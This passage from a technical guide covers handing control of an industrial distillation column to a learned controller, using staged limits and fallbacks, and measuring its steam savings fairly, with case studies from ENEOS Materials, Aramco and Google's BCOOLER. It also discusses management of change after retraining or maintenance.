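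For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was practical because the process was slow. One adjustment every 15 minutes comes to 32 in an eight-hour shift, and the operators would have had to make them anyway.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, fixed rules limited the controller's outputs, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. The controller ran for 35 days, until 21 February. Operators never took over, and all the product met specification. Thirty-five days is far too short to show that failures are rare, but it was a long first run for a column that people had always adjusted by hand.

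During those weeks, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. He told Yokogawa that the operators were a little nervous at first, because it did things with the valves they had not thought of, but that they are now comfortable with it. The trial had no manual takeover, so none of these calls can have led to one.

Even if the calls were harmless nerves, as he suggests, they show that some operators did not feel free to use the off switch without asking. With wide clamps, a phone call could use up much of the time before the level reaches its limit. The record of "no manual takeover" also partly reflects the advice that operators got on the phone. At another plant, the manager should tell operators before the first shift that they may stop the controller without asking and won't have to defend the decision. The log should also record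 every time someone wanted to stop the controller and didn't.

The accounts disagree about the next step. Yokogawa's case study reports that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could stay in use after the shutdown, even though the plant had changed. Perhaps the old model still worked and the team improved it anyway. Either way, the 35 days and the following year may belong to two different versions, so a buyer who hears of a long record should ask which version produced it.

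ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after it had run for almost a year. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years. The staff are working on a new model that should hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They plan to keep the present model installed as a second fallback and return to it if the new one performs poorly.

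The first fallback is manual control, which depends on a skill operators now rarely use. Someone who joined the team in 2023 may never have adjusted the two valves every 15 minutes through a night shift. The companies don't mention regular practice in their accounts. A manual shift every month or two would keep operators in practice, but it would use some extra steam.

All of this information comes from the companies involved. Yokogawa sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage, which reports a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's user conference. Still, four years of routine use is good evidence that the customer finds the controller worth having. The accounts leave out figures that another plant would need to copy the method, such as how many recommendations the operators rejected in those six months and how often the fixed limits restricted an output.

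### Several controllers at Fadhili

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers work together on acid gas removal, in which a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa (2025) reports that its engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them section by section, in three phases, until the controllers ran the core of the process.

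Switching the controllers on in phases makes sense here because each new one changes the conditions for the others. If one reduces the flow of amine, the one that sets the steam has less liquid to heat. But phases cover only some of the combinations that can arise later. A plant that switches on three controllers one after another runs in four of the eight possible combinations: none, the first, the first two, and all three. If the first controller later fails while the other two keep running, the plant is in a combination that nobody has tried. The owner can test the four untried combinations in the simulator, or have all three controllers hand back control whenever one of them does.

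In October 2025, Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and a large drop in manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, but its chief executive said the results had "already exceeded expectations". The evaluation does not seem to have appeared in the press by early December 2026, though Aramco may have presented one at a technical conference. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes Aramco's AI agents in general as acting autonomously within guardrails, one of which is a human in the loop. That could mean a person who approves every move or one who watches a screen, and the plant needs very different safeguards for each.

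Connecting a learned controller to a plant is probably getting easier. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that supports control by AI and has AI functions built in as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The plant's owner still has to choose the limits and decide when to relax them.

### When to go forward, hold or go back

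For the butadiene column, the handover could have four stages. The numbers are illustrative. In the first three stages, valve ranges and feed changes are measured from their values at handover, and the controller hands back control if the feed changes by more than the stage allows.

| Stage | The controller may move | Feed may change by | Hours | Time until the level reaches 70% if every move is wrong |
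|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom valve, 2 points either way | 2 points | Day shifts | 58 minutes |
| 2 | Both valves, 5 points either way | 5 points | Day shifts | 16 minutes |
| 3 | Both valves, 10 points either way | 10 points | All | 11 minutes |
| 4 | Both valves, full range | 20 points | All | Under 9 minutes |

The last column assumes that the feed jumps by the full amount while the controller moves its valves the wrong way as fast as it is allowed to. In stage 1, a feed increase of 2 points requires the bottom valve to open by 1.5 points. If the controller closes it by 2 points instead, the valve is 3.5 points too far closed and the level rises by 0.35 points a minute.

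The time shrinks most between stages 1 and 2, so a cautious team might add a stage there. After that, the clamps widen a great deal but the time falls only from 16 minutes to just under 9, because the speed limit of one point a minute is now the main constraint. Relaxing the speed limit as well would shorten the time much more. Within each stage it also helps to widen the valve range first and the feed range a few days later, so that a bad result has one likely cause.

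Moving to the next stage should require certain events as well as a number of hours, since 80 uneventful hours show little. To leave stage 2, the team might require 80 hours, ten handovers in each direction, three feed changes of at least 4 points, and one drill in which an engineer stops the heartbeat. The positions the controller requests should also lie inside the clamps at least 95% of the time, because otherwise the good results may be due to the clamps.

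**Holding** means staying in the same stage while the evidence is incomplete or someone is still investigating an unexplained event. Reasons to hold include a sensor under repair and an unexplained stop by an operator.

The controller goes back one stage if it breaks a soft limit for longer than the criteria allow, or if its own moves trigger the fallback. It returns to the simulator after the first shutdown it causes, or after any failure of the fallback. Under the acceptance criteria, a second shutdown ends the project. Anyone on shift can order a step back, but both the plant manager and the safety engineer from outside the project must approve a step forward.

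The rules might work like this in stage 2. In the first week, the level stays between 47% and 53%, but the steam valve spends 30% of the time at the lower limit of its clamp. The log shows that the controller tried to cut the steam by 8 points, but the clamp limited the cut to 5. The team stays in stage 2. In the simulator, the deeper cut keeps the product within specification, so the team widens the steam clamp to 8 points, changes nothing else, and has the laboratory test the product more often.

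In the second week the feed pump trips. The feed leaves its permitted range, the PID loop takes over the bottom valve, and the operators handle the rest. This is no reason to go back a step, because the controller and the fallback both worked as intended. Two days later an operator stops the controller because the bottom valve keeps moving back and forth. The team again holds at the current step and finds that the valve sticks. After the repair the 80 hours start again, because the valve now responds differently.

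In the third week the feed rises by 4 points, and the level stays above 55% for 40 minutes when the criteria allow 30. The controller goes back to stage 1, even though the level never passes 57% and the product is fine. Someone will probably argue that 57% is harmless. They may be right, but they should have raised this when the team was writing the limit.

### What tight limits hide

Tight limits keep the early stages safe partly by keeping the controller away from difficult conditions. Suppose the feed jumps by 20 points in one shift out of 100. A controller that runs only on weekday day shifts will encounter such a jump once every 20 weeks on average, and will then hand back control at once because the feed has left the permitted range. The controller therefore handles its first large jump in stage 4, when people have the least time to step in.

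The team can reduce this problem by causing the change deliberately. At the start of stage 4, operators raise the feed by 10 points, then 15, then 20, on days they choose and with an engineer beside them. This disturbs production a little, but everyone is ready to take over. Nobody should deliberately cause a steam failure or a blocked sensor connection on a running column, so for those the owner has to rely on the simulator, tests of the control system and the separate shutdown equipment.

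Tight limits are a bigger drawback when the controller also learns on the plant. The cooling program that Luo and colleagues tested retrained every day on all the data so far, and each day added only about 300 records. The facility manager expected it to match the old rules within a few weeks. Narrower limits would have given it less varied data to learn from.

For an outdoor column, a year is a sensible length for the last stage because it covers every season. The extra staff will normally have gone back to other work long before the year ends, so the team should arrange for an engineer to return to the control room for the first really hot week.

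## Measuring whether the new controller is better

By the last stage of the handover, the plant has months of records of the learned controller running the column. Checking whether the controller has met the target of at least 5% less steam per tonne takes some care, because steam use also depends on the weather, the feed and the state of the reboiler. Most of the usual measures can also improve while the plant runs no better than before.

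### The usual measures

Variability normally means the standard deviation of a measurement. Reducing it earns money mainly by letting operators run closer to a limit. Suppose a product must be at least 99.5% pure and its purity has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a careful operator aims for 99.7%. If a new controller halves the standard deviation, aiming for 99.6% is about as safe and takes less steam, but the plant saves nothing unless the operator lowers the target.

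Averaging the data before measuring variability can make the variability look small. In *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, Harris and Seppala analysed about 5,000 one-minute samples from an industrial distillation column and found a seven-minute cycle in the bottom flow and the reboiler level. Hourly averages would have hidden this cycle almost completely.

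A very steady level can also be the wrong goal. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, graded 26,000 PID loops for the control company Honeywell around 2000. They marked a level loop as poor if it passed too much variation on to the flow leaving the vessel, because these loops are usually meant to smooth out surges. A controller that holds the column's level within 1 point by swinging the bottom valve gives the next unit an uneven feed.

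The percentage of time outside limits is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how long each excursion lasted or how far it went. Two percent of a 30-day month is 14.4 hours, which could be about 29 half-hour excursions or a single one of 14.4 hours. A level of 56% also counts the same as one of 69% if both are outside the limits.

The share of time a controller is switched on can be an almost meaningless measure. Desborough and Miller report that up to 30% of model predictive controllers were out of use, and that operators had clamped the limits of a similar number so tightly that they did almost nothing. A clamped controller still scores 100%. The score also depends on which hours are counted. If a learned controller runs for 95% of the hours inside its operating envelope, and the envelope covers 60% of the year, it runs for 57% of the year.

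The number of operator interventions depends on what the team counts as one. According to Desborough and Miller, operators make hundreds in a shift, including changes to setpoints, modes, valve positions and controller limits. A lower count may mean that the controller needs less help, but it may also mean that operators have stopped watching or have been asked to leave the controller alone.

Valve travel is the sum of a valve's movements, regardless of direction. A thousand moves of 0.1 points and ten moves of 10 points both total 100 points, although a valve making the smaller moves is in motion almost constantly. If the log contains only commands, the total may be much higher than the actual travel of a sticking valve. Travel can be low because control is smooth or because the controller lets the level drift.

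Energy per tonne of product falls when production rises, because some heat is lost at any output. If a column needs 2 tonnes of steam an hour plus 0.8 tonnes for each tonne of product, it uses 1.0 tonnes of steam per tonne of product at 10 tonnes an hour and 0.96 at 12.5, a 4% saving with no change of controller. A controller can also cut steam use by lowering product quality, so the tonnage should include only product within specification.

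Reporting several measures side by side, as Lademann and colleagues did in Darmstadt, makes it harder to hide a loss in one behind a gain in another.

### Savings that reappear next door

Energy use can also move to equipment outside the trial. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a building over five cold days. An advanced controller heated a quarter of the floor area, and the old one heated the rest. The cost of heating that quarter fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But the controller had mostly kept the quarter cooler, so heat flowed in from the other rooms, which cost $1.21 more to heat. The saving for the whole building was $0.62, or 1.5%.

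They also derive a general rule. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building,

overestimate ÷ true saving = heat flow to the other rooms per degree ÷ heat flow to the outdoors per degree

In the simulated building this ratio is 2, so the true saving is about a third of the apparent one. In a room with no outside walls, none of the apparent saving is real. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly corrected for this heat flow.

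Units in a chemical plant also affect each other through the pipes that connect them. If the learned controller saves steam by letting more of the lighter substance leave at the bottom of a distillation column, the next column may have to boil it off. The trial should therefore count the steam used by both columns.

### The Harris index

A standard deviation alone gives no idea of how much better any controller could do. The Harris index, named after the chemical engineer Thomas Harris, compares the measured variance (the standard deviation squared) with the lowest one achievable:

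index = lowest achievable variance ÷ measured variance

The lowest variance depends on the delay between a valve movement and its first effect. Suppose the plant takes one reading a minute and a valve movement shows up two readings later. A random shock arrives with a variance of 1. It appears in full in the first reading, and 0.7 of it remains in the next. No controller can affect either reading, because nothing it does arrives in time. From the third reading on, an ideal controller could cancel the shock completely. New shocks keep arriving, so even under ideal control each reading contains one new shock and 0.7 of the previous one, which gives a variance of

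1² + 0.7² = 1.49

If the measured variance is 2.4, the index is 1.49/2.4, or 0.62. An ideal controller would remove 38% of the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only 21%, from 1.55 to 1.22. Harris and Seppala express the same comparison as the inverse of the index (1.61 here) and as one minus the index (0.38), so a reader has to check whether a higher number means better control.

The index is popular because it needs no experiment on the plant. The coefficients within the delay are the same under any feedback controller, so an engineer can estimate them by fitting a time-series model to ordinary operating data. The engineer has to know the delay, and overstating it makes the controller look better than it is. If 0.6 of the shock remains in the third reading and the engineer enters a delay of three readings, the minimum rises to 1.85 and the index to 0.77.

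The index takes no account of valve movement, and the ideal controller may need moves that no plant would accept. Harris and Seppala describe a gentler benchmark, proposed by Horch and Isaksson, in which the error fades gradually once the delay is over. If 80% of it may remain from each reading to the next, the benchmark variance in the example is

1 + 0.7²/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.36

The controller with a variance of 2.4 then does almost exactly what its owner wants, despite its index of 0.62.

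The basic calculation also assumes that the process and controller are linear and that no valve is at its limit. A neural network is usually nonlinear, so an index measured in a quiet week may not hold at another feed rate. Variance around the average also misses a steady offset, so a level that stays at 54% all week can score well even if its setpoint is different. Harris and Seppala recommend using the mean squared distance from the setpoint to detect such offsets. Even with a perfect index of 1, the product can be outside specification, and the plant then has to shorten the delay or reduce the disturbances.

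For the learned controller on the column, the index is at most a diagnostic. The controller's task is to save steam while keeping the level within five points of the target, and holding the level as steady as possible would leave it less freedom to save steam. Desborough and Miller consider minimum variance virtually irrelevant for controllers that optimise within limits.

### Setting up a fair comparison

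The simplest trial compares the months before and after the change, but maintenance in between can distort the result. At ENEOS Materials, for example, a maintenance shutdown came between the column's first 35 days of direct control and the controller's return to service. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller becomes more efficient once its heat exchanger is cleaned, and the same should be true of a fouled reboiler. Engineers who compare performance across a shutdown can therefore mistake the effect of cleaning for an improvement in control.

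A company with several similar units can compare the unit running the new controller with those that kept the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a trial at a Chinese hotel chain, where researchers compared five pilot hotels with weighted combinations of 271 others. Few companies have that many distillation columns, but a company with even one similar column could use it to detect a change in feedstock or weather that affected both.

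The choice of which units to test also matters. The same survey reports an inventory program at the retailer Alibaba that cut the time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days in a pilot on hand-picked international products. When the program took over all international products, the reduction was one day. Alibaba measured the two results by different methods, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, an owner should be wary of a trial on the column where everyone expects the new controller to do best.

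On a single unit, the two controllers can alternate by day, so that both run in similar weather and with an equally fouled reboiler. Alternation works only if each controller's effects fade quickly after the switch, and it may miss problems that take several days to build up. If the plant has a two-day rhythm, such as a feed delivery every other morning, strict alternation gives one controller all the delivery days. Tossing a coin to decide which controller goes first in each pair of days avoids this.

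Matching corrects for any differences in operating conditions that remain, by comparing the controllers under the same conditions. Suppose the old controller uses 1.10 tonnes of steam per tonne of product at low feed and 1.00 at high feed, and makes half its product in each condition, for an average of 1.05. The new one uses 5% less in both. If it makes 80% of its product at low feed, its average is 1.026 and it appears to save 2%. If it makes 80% at high feed, it appears to save almost 8%. Comparing low feed with low feed and high with high gives the correct 5% in both cases.

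The matching conditions should be ones the controller can't influence. Outdoor temperature is safe, and so is the feed if another unit sets it. Reflux is a bad choice, because a controller that wastes steam by boiling too hard also raises the reflux. Its wasteful hours would be compared with high-reflux hours when the old controller needed that much steam, which would hide the waste.

### The BCOOLER trial

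Google, DeepMind and Trane combined alternation with matching when they tested BCOOLER against Trane's rules at two sites. The sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, in a season when the weather shifted between warm and cool. Luo and colleagues show one trial that ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August.

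Control switched between BCOOLER and the old rules every day. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every other Monday, every other Tuesday and so on, so both got a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch, sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same band. The final figure was the average of these differences, weighted by the time spent in each band.

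BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the limits on temperatures and flows about as well as the rules did. It still saved energy in hot weather and at high load, but less than in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because there are fewer choices to optimise when equipment runs close to full capacity.

When a controller's saving varies with load, its average saving depends on the season. Suppose a controller saves 15% in low-load hours and 5% in high-load hours. If low-load hours account for 70% of the energy used during the trial, the average saving is 12%. If they account for only 40% over a full year, it is 9%. An owner should ask for the saving in each load band and use the site's own weather and load to calculate the average.

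The saving also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: BCOOLER had more data to learn from, engineers fixed its software, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. Because the program retrained every day, the 9% and 13% savings were measured across a series of versions. A later version might do better, and the first one probably did worse. These figures are acceptable for judging the whole service, including its engineers, but a plant that freezes its controller before acceptance needs to measure the saving from the frozen version.

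### How many days a trial needs

Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for either saving. Three months of alternating days make about 45 pairs, and whether that is enough depends on how much the measured saving varies from pair to pair.

Suppose the team compares each day under the learned controller with its neighbour under the old one, and these differences have a standard deviation s of 8%. To detect a true saving d, the trial needs about

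pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. For a 5% saving, this comes to 7.84 × (8/5)², or about 20 pairs.

This assumes that the pairs are independent. In practice, a hot spell or a poor batch of feed can affect several pairs in a row, which then partly repeat the same information. If each difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, and the correlation fades at that rate from pair to pair, the required number rises by a factor of

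(1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.86

That makes about 38 pairs, or 76 days. Smaller savings take much longer:

| True saving | Pairs needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 76 |
| 3% | 104 | 208 |
| 2% | 233 | 466 |
| 1% | 932 | 1,864 |

The bottom rows matter because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports typical gains of only one or two percent over well-established methods. Most of the survey's cases come from online services, which can collect thousands of comparisons in an afternoon. Detecting a 1% saving on a single plant column would take more than five years.

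If BCOOLER's sites varied as much as this example, 45 pairs would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The 9% and 13% savings would then both be clearly real, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

Detecting a saving is also easier than showing that it is large enough. After 38 pairs the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a measured saving of 5% is compatible with a true saving of 1.5% to 8.5%. If the true saving is 8%, the trial needs 208 days to distinguish it from the required 5%. Before the trial, the team has to decide whether the measured average must reach 5% or whether the whole range must lie above it. Under the first rule, a controller with a true saving of 4% will pass more than a quarter of the time.

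The easiest way to shorten the trial is to reduce the variation between days. If matching days by feed and weather halves the standard deviation, the trial needs only a quarter as many pairs. The team should fix the end date in advance, because checking the running average every morning and stopping on a good day can show savings that don't exist.

### Better than what?

The percentage saved depends as much on the old controller as on the new one. Yokogawa puts the steam saving on the ENEOS Materials column at 40% compared with manual control. Suppose manual control uses 100 units of steam on average, the best shift of operators uses 80, a well-tuned automatic loop would use 75, and the learned controller uses 60. The learned controller then saves 40% compared with average manual control, 25% compared with the best shift, and 20% compared with the automatic loop.

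Manual control was a fair baseline for ENEOS Materials, where earlier attempts at automation had failed. A buyer whose column already has a working automatic loop should expect a smaller saving. Yokogawa initially reported that Fadhili used 10–15% less amine and steam. Before using those figures in a business case, a buyer would want to know which months and which way of running the plant they refer to.

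Many existing loops are easy to outperform. Desborough and Miller rated only about a third of their 26,000 loops as acceptable or better, and 36% were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time. They also describe a unit at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland where a temperature cycle stopped a feed-maximising program from running safely. Engineers retuned some PID loops, updated a few process models and adjusted the temperature limits, after which the program could run and throughput rose. If the refinery had installed a learned controller in the same month, people would probably have credited it with the increase.

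The old controller should be tuned before the trial, as the rules at BCOOLER's sites were. Luo and colleagues point out that BCOOLER would probably save more at an average plant, where nobody has tuned the rules, but the owner of such a plant could get part of that saving from tuning alone.

Some trials never run the old controller, and instead use a model to estimate how much energy it would have used. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* lists earlier trials in homes and marks whether each had a measured or a simulated baseline. If a simulated baseline is 5% too high, a controller that saves nothing will appear to save almost 5%.

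### Why a good average says nothing about upsets

Suppose the column uses $1 million of steam a year, so a 5% saving is worth $50,000, and an unplanned shutdown costs $400,000. One extra shutdown every eight years would cancel the saving, and a controller that saves 5% but causes one extra shutdown a year loses the owner $350,000 a year. In a 76-day alternating trial, that controller runs for 38 days and has a 90% chance of causing no extra shutdown. The trial would then show the steam saving but not the much larger loss.

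More days of ordinary running make the controller's average more precise but provide little evidence about how it handles upsets. With two feed pump trips a year, there is roughly an 80% chance that none happens during the controller's 38 days, and even a badly handled trip would barely change the average.

The analysis can also hide the learned controller's failures. Teams often leave out abnormal days, and if they drop the two hours after an unplanned fallback, as they do after a planned switch, they could exclude the worst part of an upset. If the learned controller lets the pressure climb and the old controller takes over as the fallback, sorting the hours by which controller was running counts all the steam used in the recovery against the old one.

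The team should therefore calculate the result a second time, counting every hour towards the controller scheduled for that day. If the saving is 6% in the first calculation and 2% in the second, the learned controller is probably leaving problems that are expensive for the old one to correct. The team should also list upsets separately, recording the cause, the highest pressure and level, and whether the shutdown system had to act. A process engineer can then compare each upset with how the old controller handled similar archived events.

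## Deciding what to retest after a change

A test result, such as a measured steam saving, applies to one version of the controller on the plant as it was during the test. Cleaning an exchanger, recalibrating a sensor or retraining the network can make that result out of date. Engineers therefore have to choose which tests to repeat after each change, since repeating all of them would keep the controller in testing indefinitely and repeating none would leave it running on outdated evidence.

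### What goes out of date

Luo and colleagues saw several kinds of change at their cooling sites within months. Scale, dirt and biofilm build up in the chillers' heat exchangers over months to years, until a cleaning removes them all at once. Temperature sensors also drift slowly and then jump. The engineers compared a chiller's thermometer with the one in the shared water pipe when only that chiller was running, since the two should then have nearly agreed. The gap between them changed abruptly when somebody calibrated the chiller sensors. Several times during the trial, engineers also edited the software that passed the program's actions to the equipment.

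Correcting a faulty sensor can make a program exceed a limit it previously met. The program had learned to use a setpoint of 47 °F for the chiller whose sensor read 2 °F too high. If a technician corrects that sensor, the same setpoint produces water 2 °F above the limit. Daily retraining may be slow to fix this, because after three months of records, the first day with the corrected sensor supplies only about 1% of the data.

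Chemical plants also change on their own. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) mentions catalysts that lose activity and column trays that separate less well. Soft sensors, which estimate a quality such as purity from other measurements, also lose accuracy over time. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) list process changes first among the practical problems from an industry survey.

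### How advanced controllers fade

Most evidence on ageing controllers concerns MPC, which has been in plants for decades. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, David Shook of the software company Matrikon writes that MPC systems commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. He divides them into four groups:

| Share | Support after commissioning | Result |
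|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months |
| 40% | Inadequate, no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good, no monitoring | Keep delivering, but less |
| 10% | Adequate, with monitoring | Deliver more than at first |

These figures are old (the article cites nothing later than 2003), Shook doesn't explain where the four shares come from, and Matrikon had a commercial interest in monitoring. A Control Global article reports that about 65% of advanced control projects are switched off in their second and third years if nobody maintains the models. Since 25% and 40% also add to 65%, the two articles may well share a source.

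Other figures are milder. Shook cites average uptimes of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants, though a controller can be switched on and still do very little. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which 33% of MPC users called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. The rate of decay is therefore quite uncertain, but few people, if any, seem to think these systems can run without maintenance.

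The causes are only partly technical. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, by Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, draws on 11 polymer production lines at seven sites of the chemical company Braskem. It lists process modifications, new product grades and the loss of staff who understood the system among the causes. Some operators were reluctant to switch a controller back on because they didn't know why someone had switched it off. In *Switching off*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, an advanced-control engineer accepts that operators often have genuine reasons for switching controllers off.

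Ordinary PID loops can be quick to repair. *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, by Kano and Ogawa, describes a plant where engineers retuned 112 of them in 12 days and cut the standard deviation of the controlled measurements by 37% on average. Engineers can retune a PID loop by adjusting three numbers, but they can't do this with a neural network, so they usually retrain it.

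### A set of weights or a training procedure

An owner can accept either a particular set of weights (the numbers inside the network) or the procedure that produces them. The cooling sites had in effect accepted a procedure, because daily retraining replaced each version before it could have its own trial. The training method, the unit tests for new models, the limits on actions, and the fallback stayed broadly the same.

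An owner can reasonably accept a procedure if its checks catch bad versions of the controller. The owner can test this directly by having the team train a few faulty versions on purpose and seeing whether the checks reject them. One version might be trained on data with a frozen level sensor, and another on data with the steam valve's signal reversed.

The frequency of retraining also matters. Suppose one new version in 100 has a serious fault and the checks catch nine out of ten faulty versions. With daily retraining, a faulty version goes into service about once every three years, compared with about once every 250 years with four retrainings a year.

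Plants drift after a controller's weights are fixed, but Forbes and colleagues point out that most chemical processes don't change quickly or often, so they have less need for fast automatic adaptation. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* also criticises methods that adapt continuously, because they don't detect when performance has become unacceptable or has recovered. For a butadiene column, retraining the controller offline a few times a year, or after a large change, should be enough.

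### Management of change

In the United States, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (rule 1910.119) already requires plants to control changes. It covers, among others, processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place, which would include many butadiene columns. Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

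The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The specification of a learned controller consists largely of the tests it has to pass, so even if a vendor argues that new weights in the same network qualify, nobody knows whether they do until someone has run those tests. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* also counts computer program revisions as equipment changes. The guidelines aren't binding and neither document mentions machine learning, but a cautious owner should treat every retraining as a change.

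Some maintenance that would not normally need a change review can still make the controller's training out of date. Examples include cleaning a reboiler, which restores it to its design condition, and swapping a worn valve for an identical one, which is a replacement in kind. **The list of events that trigger a retest therefore has to include more than the changes covered by the safety rule.** Maintenance records are a good place to find these additional events, because OSHA requires plants to document each inspection and test of their process equipment, including controls and sensors.

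The guidelines suggest a checklist for minor, well-understood changes, and a hazard evaluation approved by operations, maintenance and safety for complex ones. The table below applies this distinction to the example column. The regression suite is a fixed set of simulated scenarios that the team reruns after each change, comparing the new results with the earlier ones.

| Change | What it could invalidate | Smallest adequate test | Who signs |
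|---|---|---|---|
| Reboiler cleaned | Learned steam valve positions; heat transfer in the simulator | Refit the simulator, run the regression suite, one day in shadow mode | Process engineer |
| Sensor recalibrated or replaced | Offsets the controller has learned; margins to limits | Check against a second instrument; replay a month of records with the correction applied | Instrument and process engineers |
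| Valve repaired or replaced | Response size, delay and sticking | Step test in both directions, regression suite | Process engineer |
| New feedstock | Training range; physical data in the simulator | Regression suite with the new feed, then a new shadow period on it | Process engineer, plant manager |
| DCS code, signal range or alarm edited | Scaling, limits, fallback | Replay through old and new versions; fallback scripts on the emulator | Control and safety engineers |
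| Controller retrained | Every response | Replay, regression suite, a week in shadow mode, then narrow limits | Operations, maintenance and safety |
| New inputs, outputs or reward | The acceptance criteria themselves | New acceptance trial | Plant manager, safety engineer from outside the project |
| Shutdown limit changed | The safety calculation; the gap between fallback and shutdown | Hazard review, then every scenario that comes near the new limit | Plant manager, safety engineer from outside the project |
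| A year with none of these | Slow drift | Replay of the year, regression suite | Process engineer |

*Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a US standard that requires procedures for reviewing and approving any change to the shutdown system other than a like-for-like replacement.

Temporary changes belong in the table too. OSHA warns that they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so each one needs a time limit. If an engineer widens the controller's steam range for a two-week test, the range should revert automatically on day 15.

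### Continuous validation

Maintenance records can miss changes to the plant. An unrecorded change may show up as a growing gap between what the simulator predicts and what the plant does. The National Academies found that little attention had gone to maintaining digital twins.

In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, for example, Mertens and Denil (2025) compared a simulator with a miniature harbour crane measuring about 50 by 70 cm. Each time the crane moved a container, the simulator computed the same move, and the software compared the predicted position, speed and swing angle with the measured ones. A continuous plant has no separate moves, so they suggest comparing fixed stretches of time. On the column, the software could start the simulator from the measured state every half hour, feed it the recorded inputs, and compare the predicted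 and measured levels 30 minutes later.

**Setting the alarm.** Mertens and Denil ran the crane normally ten times and used the worst error as the threshold. That threshold is too low for a plant. If each of 11 normal runs is equally likely to have the worst error, the 11th has a one-in-11 chance of exceeding the first ten. At 48 comparisons a day, the column would produce about four false alarms daily. Using the worst error from a month of normal operation would reduce this to about one a month, but it would miss smaller changes.

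The choice of error measure matters just as much. To imitate worn bearings, the researchers raised the top speed in the simulator by 2% to 20%, so that the real crane fell short of it. A gap as small as 2% showed up in the average relative error in position, but the root-mean-square error in position showed it only at 10%, and another measure hardly changed even at 20%. All of these measures had worked in an earlier test, run entirely in simulation, with a wrong rope length. A team should therefore try its measures on real records that span a known change, such as last year's cleaning.

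**Telling a changed plant from a failed sensor.** The crane software detects a mismatch but doesn't identify its cause. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences against cyberattacks on control systems, treats gradual drift as a maintenance matter and only an abrupt change as a possible attack. That rule would flag the cleaning of an exchanger as a possible attack, although the abrupt change it causes is harmless.

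Measuring condensate flow as well as level helps explain a forecast error. If the measured level falls below the forecast, the reboiler may be boiling off more liquid, or the feed meter may have started to read high. More steam condenses at the same valve position only in the first case, so the condensate flow distinguishes the two. The half-hourly check also misses a constant error in the level sensor. If the sensor always reads 3 points high, the starting and final levels are both off by the same amount and the forecast still looks correct, so finding the error takes another level sensor.

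**Updating the model.** If the equations still hold, software can search for the parameter value that makes the model's predictions match the measurements again. On the crane, the true top speed was 0.282 m/s. The search gave 0.294 on average from one starting guess and 0.279 from another, so the result depends partly on the starting guess. If no value restores the match, something structural has changed and the team needs a new model, a step that Mertens and Denil leave out.

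Ordinary operating data may not be enough for the update. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) proposes correcting models without disturbing the plant, but notes that this may repair only part of a model. Step tests provide more information. Forbes and colleagues describe one at a Saudi Aramco refinery that moved seven inputs at once and took about four days. Software can then load the new model into the running controller, but the group insists that engineers first understand what changed in the process.

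### The morning after a cleaning

Suppose technicians clean the column's reboiler overnight. The simulator's half-hour level forecast is normally off by 1 point on average, and the alarm threshold for this error is 1.6 points. By morning the error is 2 points, and the real level is nearly always below the forecast.

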